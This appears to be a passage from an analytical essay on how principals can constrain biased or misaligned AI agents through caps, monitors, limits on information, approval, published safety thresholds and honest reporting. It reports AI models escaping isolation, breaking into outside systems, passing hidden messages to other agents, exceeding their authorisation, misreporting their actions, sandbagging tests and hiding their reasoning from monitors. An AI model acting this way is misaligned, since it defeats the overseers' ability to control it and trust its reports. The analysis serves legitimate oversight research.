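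The last row of the table, which is not part of the original comparison, changes the conclusion. A principal who ignores the monitor and sets a cap itself does better than with approval or permissions, however likely the actor is to be biased. Only a monitor that sets rewards can beat this cap, and only when the chance of a biased actor is above about 15%.

The principal can improve on all of these by restricting which rewards the monitor may choose. Suppose the actor's bias can be anything up to 0.3. The monitor reports the bias, and the actor then pays a price that exactly cancels the reported bias. The actor may take any action from 0 to 1 or one of two absurd actions, say −0.6 and 1.6. Bergemann and colleagues set the rewards for the absurd actions so that they tempt the actor only if the monitor has misreported.

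If the actor's bias is 0.3, the monitor would like to report 0.2, because the actor would then choose the state plus 0.1. But the actor would also choose 1.6 whenever the state was above 0.9. The monitor would lose 0.030, compared with 0.010 if it told the truth, so it tells the truth and the principal loses nothing. The principal needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

This depends on the monitor diagnosing the actor accurately. If the monitor honestly believes the actor's bias is 0.27 when it is 0.3, the actor takes 1.6 in 3% of states and the principal loses 0.012. The principal would have lost only 0.010 with an accurate monitor that could choose rewards freely.

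### Limiting the AI's information and influence

A bias of 0.4 is a fairly mild form of misalignment, because the AI still wants the action to rise with the state. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that either wants exactly what the principal wants or wants to do as much harm as possible. The principal makes the final decision but limits the information the AI receives.

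Suppose a hospital knows that a risky treatment would help 40% of its patients and harm the rest. It gains 1 for each patient it helps, loses 1 for each it harms, and gets 0 for each it doesn't treat. With no further information, it should treat nobody. The hospital gives the AI one fact about each patient, which divides the patients into two groups, one with 40% of them and the other with 60%. It then asks the AI how many patients in each group the treatment would help, and treats a group if the AI reports that the number is at least half.

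In the best case, the 40% group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI says so. The hospital gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the AI divides the patients the same way but falsely reports that nobody in the 40% group needs treatment and that two thirds of the 60% group do. This matches the overall rate of 40% in the hospital's records, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The hospital then treats the whole 60% group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

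The hospital can limit the harm by using a fact that picks out a smaller group. If the group is just under 20% of patients, the AI can't get the hospital to treat the others, because it would have to claim that half of them, or more than 40% of all patients, need treatment.

| Size of the group the AI can pick out | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
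| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

If the hospital weights the aligned and misaligned cases by their probabilities, it should let the AI pick out the 40% group when the chance of misalignment is below a third, use the smaller group when it is between a third and a half, and tell the AI nothing when it is above a half.

When the treatment would help only 30% of patients, the AI can never get the larger group treated. A hospital willing to mistreat at most 10% of its patients can use a fact that picks out 10% of them, which limits its gain or loss to 0.1. But a hospital that weighs the cases by probability would not choose this compromise. Each extra patient the AI can affect adds equally to the possible gain and the possible loss, so the hospital should allow the full 30% if the AI is probably aligned and nothing if it probably isn't.

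A compromise becomes worthwhile if the hospital can also limit how informative the fact is. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 50%. The best kind of fact might identify a group of 16% who all need treatment, but can never show that fewer than 16% of any group need it. In the best case, the hospital gains 0.16. In the worst case, it treats the wrong 16% but loses only 0.11, because some of them still benefit. Information that can prove a need for treatment but can't rule one out therefore helps an aligned AI more than it helps a misaligned one.

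In a revised version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) have the hospital fix in advance what share of each group to treat, and the AI chooses which patients. In the original example, fixing the share at 40% improves the worst case from −0.6 to −0.4. A cautious hospital should rely on the AI only for groups in which about half the patients would benefit. In a group where 45% would benefit, treating patients at random loses only 0.1 per patient treated, so a misaligned AI with slightly informative data can't do much harm.

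A principal can also limit how strongly it reacts to an AI's advice. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies an adviser that tells the truth with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. Suppose an AI knows whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the lender initially thinks both outcomes are equally likely. The lender states a probability of repayment, and its loss is the squared error. If the AI is 80% likely to be honest, the lender should treat a confident "yes" as a probability of 0.8 and a confident "no" as 0.2. Its worst-case loss is then 0.16, compared with 0.20 if it believed the AI completely and 0.25 if it ignored it. In general, the best rule takes moderate reports at face value and replaces extreme ones with the nearest belief the principal will accept.

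Unlike the cap, this rule requires no commitment. If a dishonest AI always lies, the probability of repayment after a "yes" is 0.8, so the lender has no reason to depart from the rule once it hears the report.

### How much the assumptions matter

All these models assume that an AI's aims don't change between when the principal sets the rules and when the AI acts. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that language models' choices are often consistent, and more so in larger models, but note that measured preferences can depend on the prompt. The single cap doesn't need stable aims, because if the bias varied from task to task, independently of the state, the principal would still need to know only its average square. The monitor's rewards are more sensitive to changes in aims. If the monitor sees a bias of 0.3 and sets its price accordingly, but the actor has no bias in the task at hand,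 the actions will be 0.2 too low and the principal will lose 0.04.

An AI's aims may also shift over a long deployment, and what it does today may affect what it is allowed to do later. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, models both, and treats future permissions as a way to reward good behaviour now. This gives a biased AI a reason to act as if it were unbiased until it has earned more freedom, so good behaviour is weaker evidence of good aims.

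The principal must also estimate how likely each bias is, though a single cap works fairly well even when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the principal thinks there is only a 5% chance that the bias is 0.4, when the chance is really 50%. It sets a cap of 0.91 and loses 0.052, still much less than the 0.080 it would lose with no cap. If it doesn't know the direction of the bias, it can set a floor as well as a cap. But these calculations assume that the principal knows what it wants in each state and that the bias is never extreme. If one possible AI would do something catastrophic within the permitted range, its average squared bias is a poor measure of the danger.

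The assumption that actions lie on a single line is harder to defend. A cap works because the principal knows that the danger is doing too much. An AI that writes software can do harm with a very small change, which a limit on the size of its changes wouldn't prevent. The general framework allows an action to be a sequence of steps, so the principal could in theory permit some sequences and forbid others. But even 30 yes-or-no choices make more than a billion sequences. The simple formulas for caps don't extend to such a list, and Bergemann and colleagues expect the best rules to be hard to compute when there are so many possible actions.

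Finally, the AI must be unable to exceed its limits, which is a separate requirement from its overseers keeping to them. Tian distinguishes what an AI is able to do from what it is authorised to do, and notes that a designer may be able to enforce the difference technically by controlling the AI's access to tools, computing power or outside systems. If this control fails, it may fail in the worst cases, because a biased AI has more to gain by getting round a cap. Suppose that in the original example an unbiased AI respects the cap of 0.72 and a biased one ignores it. The principal's loss is then 0.084, slightly more than the 0.080 it would lose with no cap, because the cap now restricts only the unbiased AI, which didn't need one.

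## Which commitments human overseers of AI can keep

The biased AI in that example defeated the cap by ignoring it, but a cap can also fail because the people who set it change their minds. People who oversee AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) mostly bind themselves in one of three ways. Some have software block any tool that isn't on a list, or any payment above a limit. Others require a person to approve each action. Some companies announce which test results will make them withhold a model or stop training it. A commitment has to be well chosen in advance and then kept, and some kinds also have to be believed.

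| | Does it depend on what the AI believes? | What tempts people to give it up | What they must foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits enforced by software | No | Limits slow the work down | Every use of a permitted tool |
| Approval of each action | Yes | Most requests are harmless, and reading them takes time | Nothing |
| Published thresholds | Yes, if the AI can influence its test results | Competitors who don't stop | Which dangers to test for |

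### Limits enforced by software

Suppose a company lets an AI agent order supplies, and the company's payment system rejects any order above £500. A £600 order will fail even if the agent doesn't know about the limit or expects the company to waive it.

A promise about how to act on reports is different. As in an earlier example, an AI that doubts a promise to grant its requests will exaggerate to allow for a possible cut. If it thinks there is a probability q that the principal will break the promise and subtract the whole overstatement, x, its best request satisfies

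x = b + qx, which gives x = b/(1 − q).

A principal who keeps the promise loses x². With a bias of 0.1, this gives the following losses.

| Chance the AI gives to a broken promise | Overstatement | Loss if the principal keeps its promise | Loss if software carries out the AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
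| 75% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.010 |

Once the AI thinks a broken promise is more than about 65% likely, an honest principal would do better to ignore it. With software, the AI's opinion of the principal doesn't matter. (It is still worth telling the AI its limits. An agent that doesn't know them may start moving a customer database and find halfway through that it isn't allowed to finish.)

Software limits also protect fairly well against temptation, because they stay in place until somebody changes them. But they are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that tighter security caused great cost and delays to the company's research, and that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. Limits also get in the way of useful work. OpenAI keeps its models in isolated environments during research, but once staff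 start using a model in their jobs, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk and relies less on isolation from then on.

An enforced limit doesn't depend on what the AI believes, but a capable AI may still find a way round it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research systems. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a flaw in the service that looks up internet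 addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now surrounds its research models with three layers of isolation and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

The designer also has to decide what to forbid. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest asking whether an action can be undone. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry can be, but sending the email or deleting the database can't, so sending and deleting call for stricter limits. An overseer can therefore set sensible limits without knowing which emails the agent will try to send.

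### Approving each action

A person who approves each action commits only to reviewing it. She still decides after hearing the request, like a principal with a veto, so an AI that can predict her reactions has a reason to word its requests to get her approval. The advantage for her is that she doesn't have to foresee what the AI will request.

An overseer may not have time to read every request for approval. OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on a famous mathematical problem about the flow of fluids. If each agent asked for approval once an hour and each request took ten seconds to read, 28 people would have to read without a break. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a manager's span of control, and consider it crucial to find out how many agents one person can oversee without tiring and making too many mistakes. They expect the answer to depend on the task.

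Even a reviewer who has time to read every request may decide that it isn't worth it. Suppose one request in 500 is harmful and would take five hours to put right, while reading a request takes a minute. Reading all 500 takes more than eight hours and saves five. If the AI becomes ten times safer, the reviewer has to read for more than 80 hours to save the same five hours. Her approval rate can't prove that she is diligent either, because when one request in 500 is harmful, a reviewer who reads everything and makes no mistakes approves 99.8% of requests, and one who reads nothing approves 100%. A company could check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting some harmful requests and counting how many they approve.

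A reviewer can deter an AI from misbehaving on purpose by reading only a random sample of its requests. Suppose the AI gains 1 if a harmful action is approved and loses 9 if she catches it, because it then loses its permissions. If she reads more than one request in ten, the AI does better to behave. But then she finds nothing wrong and is tempted to stop checking. Software can help her keep the commitment by choosing the sample and holding each sampled action until she answers a question about it. Sampling deters only an AI that expects it, while a spending limit works even if the AI doesn't know about it.

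OpenAI uses software to reduce the number of approval requests that people see. It generally requires staff who write code with its agents to use Auto-Review, a tool that checks the agents' actions and refers those that look risky back to the user. People can then spend longer on each request, but they depend on the tool to detect the danger and to catch agents that don't ask for approval when they should.

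Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that managers may keep the right to sign off on decisions while losing control of them in practice. If an AI system chooses which options to present and how to describe them, it can acquire what Aghion and Tirole called real authority. For example, a manager who picks from three options isn't in control if the system left out the best one.

### Thresholds announced in advance

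Many AI companies publish a *safety framework*, which describes what they will do if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. The company thus commits itself before it sees the evidence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists nine companies whose frameworks include thresholds for dangerous abilities, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

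Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice under the oversight of a board committee. The company therefore judges for itself what counts as sufficient, which makes the promise easier to keep but harder for outsiders to rely on.

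Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead contains a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with some external review, and recommendations for the whole industry.

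Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member would rather respond more flexibly than be bound in advance. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone.

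In the economic models, a principal is tempted to break its promise because of what it learns from the agent. Here the temptation came from rivals, and a company might have kept a promise that depended on what its rivals did. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if neither does. If only one pauses, it gets nothing and the other gets 4. If one company promises to pause whatever happens, its rival gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing, so the rival continues and the first company gets nothing. If the company instead promises to pause only if the rival does, the rival gets 3 by pausing and 1 by continuing, so both pause. This works only if each company can check what the other is doing. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and OpenAI has called for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

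Dropping a promise damages trust even if the reasons are good. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes outsiders who concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. If that view spreads, other companies gain less from keeping their own promises, because fewer people will believe them.

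Legal requirements are harder for a company to drop than voluntary practices. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. But OpenAI notes that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, and it can still change those on its own.

OpenAI also took several expensive precautions in 2026. In August, it announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release and was holding back its largest planned run. In September, it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The model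 would also go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The cancellation shows that a company will sometimes give up a release because of its own test results, even with competitors close behind. It is weaker evidence that companies keep commitments, because Jain described the bar only in general terms. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was following a rule it had set beforehand or using its judgement at the time, and a company that uses its judgement might decide differently under more pressure.

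Thresholds are also weaker if the AI can influence its test results. The AI may fail on purpose to avoid tighter limits, as in the model by Bergemann and colleagues, or behave well only while it thinks it is being tested. In both cases, the company's rule is partly a rule for acting on the AI's reports, so, like other such rules, it depends on what the AI believes.

### Binding the AI to honest reports

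The alternative is to bind the AI, as the garage bound itself to hand over the printout. This could help the principal more. At a bias of 0.1, the principal's loss would be zero if the AI always reported the state truthfully, compared with 0.0087 under the best cap.

Honesty doesn't have to be perfect to be worth more than a cap. Suppose the AI reports truthfully with probability p and otherwise says whatever best serves its own aims. The principal can't tell which, so it lowers every report by the average exaggeration. A dishonest AI allows for this and exaggerates by b/p. Its actions end up too high by b, while honest reports lead to actions that are slightly too low. Away from the ends of the range, the average loss is

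b²(1 − p)/p.

If the AI is honest 90% of the time, the loss is 0.0011, about an eighth of the loss under the cap. The loss is lower than under the cap as long as the AI is honest more than about 54% of the time.

A developer can come closest to a binding commitment by having software write the reports. For example, software can record every command an agent runs and store the record where the agent can't alter it. This record shows what the agent did but not what it knew. It may show that the agent didn't run a test on some code, but not whether the agent suspected that the test would fail.

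The reasoning that a model writes out before it acts can fill some of this gap. OpenAI now checks how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release, and considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat. But the model produces this text itself, and nothing guarantees that the text is complete. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

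Developers also train models to be honest. OpenAI, for example, says it trains its models to be more truthful about their actions, abilities and limitations. This doesn't always work. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the previous model at reporting what it had done. Tests caught the problem, so developers may be able to measure a model's honesty before they can guarantee it. That would be enough to estimate p, provided the model is as honest in use as it is in tests. But Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which models recognised tests and adjusted their behaviour.

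Training can also bind a model in ways its users don't want. According to Park, an organisation that buys an AI system is delegating to something whose limits the vendor has already set. The organisation can change its instructions to the system but not the underlying training. To measure the effect, Park gave several models 20 business decisions with two options each, then changed the circumstances to see whether the models' recommendations would change. Of two versions of the same model, the one that had been through this training was much less likely to switch. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid.

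Park also calculates how far a model's behaviour must move before it reverses a recommendation, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The distance is 0.51 if the model normally recommends an option 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. The vendor has therefore made a commitment that the customer can't undo, whether the customer is giving in to temptation or has a good reason. The theory of sender commitment assumes that the receiver knows the reporting rule, but the organisations Park describes don't, because vendors keep much of it private.

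Honest reports and enforced limits work well together, because the limits matter most when honesty fails badly. Suppose software carries out whatever action the AI names. The AI names the right action 90% of the time, but in the other 10% its preferred action is 2 higher than the principal's. Without a limit, the average loss is 0.40, nearly five times the loss from ignoring the AI. With the best cap, about 0.76, the loss is 0.019. The overseer can also use honest reports to learn which limits are too tight.

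OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, takes a similar approach but changes the mix of safeguards as a model moves towards release. According to 日本時事新聞, the company does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies on isolation and monitoring at that stage. It gives more weight to the model's trained behaviour once staff and customers are using it, after a safety review at each step. This seems sensible, but the limits are then loosest when the model has the most users.

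### Cases nobody foresaw

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) argues that nobody can write instructions for an AI that cover every situation, just as nobody can write a complete contract. A worker who agrees to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in his way even though his contract doesn't mention vases, because courts and customs supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Fixed limits have the same problem, because whoever writes them has to imagine what could go wrong.

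A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones when something unexpected comes up, because it blocks any action nobody thought of instead of allowing it. Blocking such an action may waste an opportunity, but it seldom does damage. However, the July break-out shows that even a list of permitted tools can allow uses nobody had in mind. OpenAI's agents were allowed to use a service for downloading software components. They used it to reach the internet, and they saved files there as messages to other agents from which OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

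The company's thresholds didn't cover this case either. The main model involved was a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the first model to receive that rating was Astra, in September. So the July model caused a serious incident without reaching the threshold. OpenAI has since accepted that it needs a broader approach than the framework provides.

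AI developers can commit in advance to a procedure instead of a particular test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would amount to a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. The developer doesn't need to predict every danger when it writes such a rule, but someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough, which brings back some of the discretion that a fixed threshold is meant to remove.

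Economists who study incomplete contracts ask who has the right to decide when the contract doesn't cover a situation. An overseer of AI agents could have software permit routine actions and block clearly dangerous ones, and have a person decide about the rest. Approval also becomes more useful this way, because the reviewer sees fewer requests and has more reason to read them. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend that in very uncertain situations, people step in when an unusual case arises instead of only at fixed checkpoints. They want agents to recognise when a request is ambiguous enough to need a human's attention. Until agents do this reliably, software has to decide which cases to refer to a person.

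The overseer can also commit to stopping when in doubt. In August, OpenAI told its teams to pause an activity if monitors reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary and the teams couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Teams can follow this rule without knowing how a breach will happen. In the September incident, monitors detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the rule covered this alert, staff took far longer than it allowed. A person still has to order a stop, but OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of that order.
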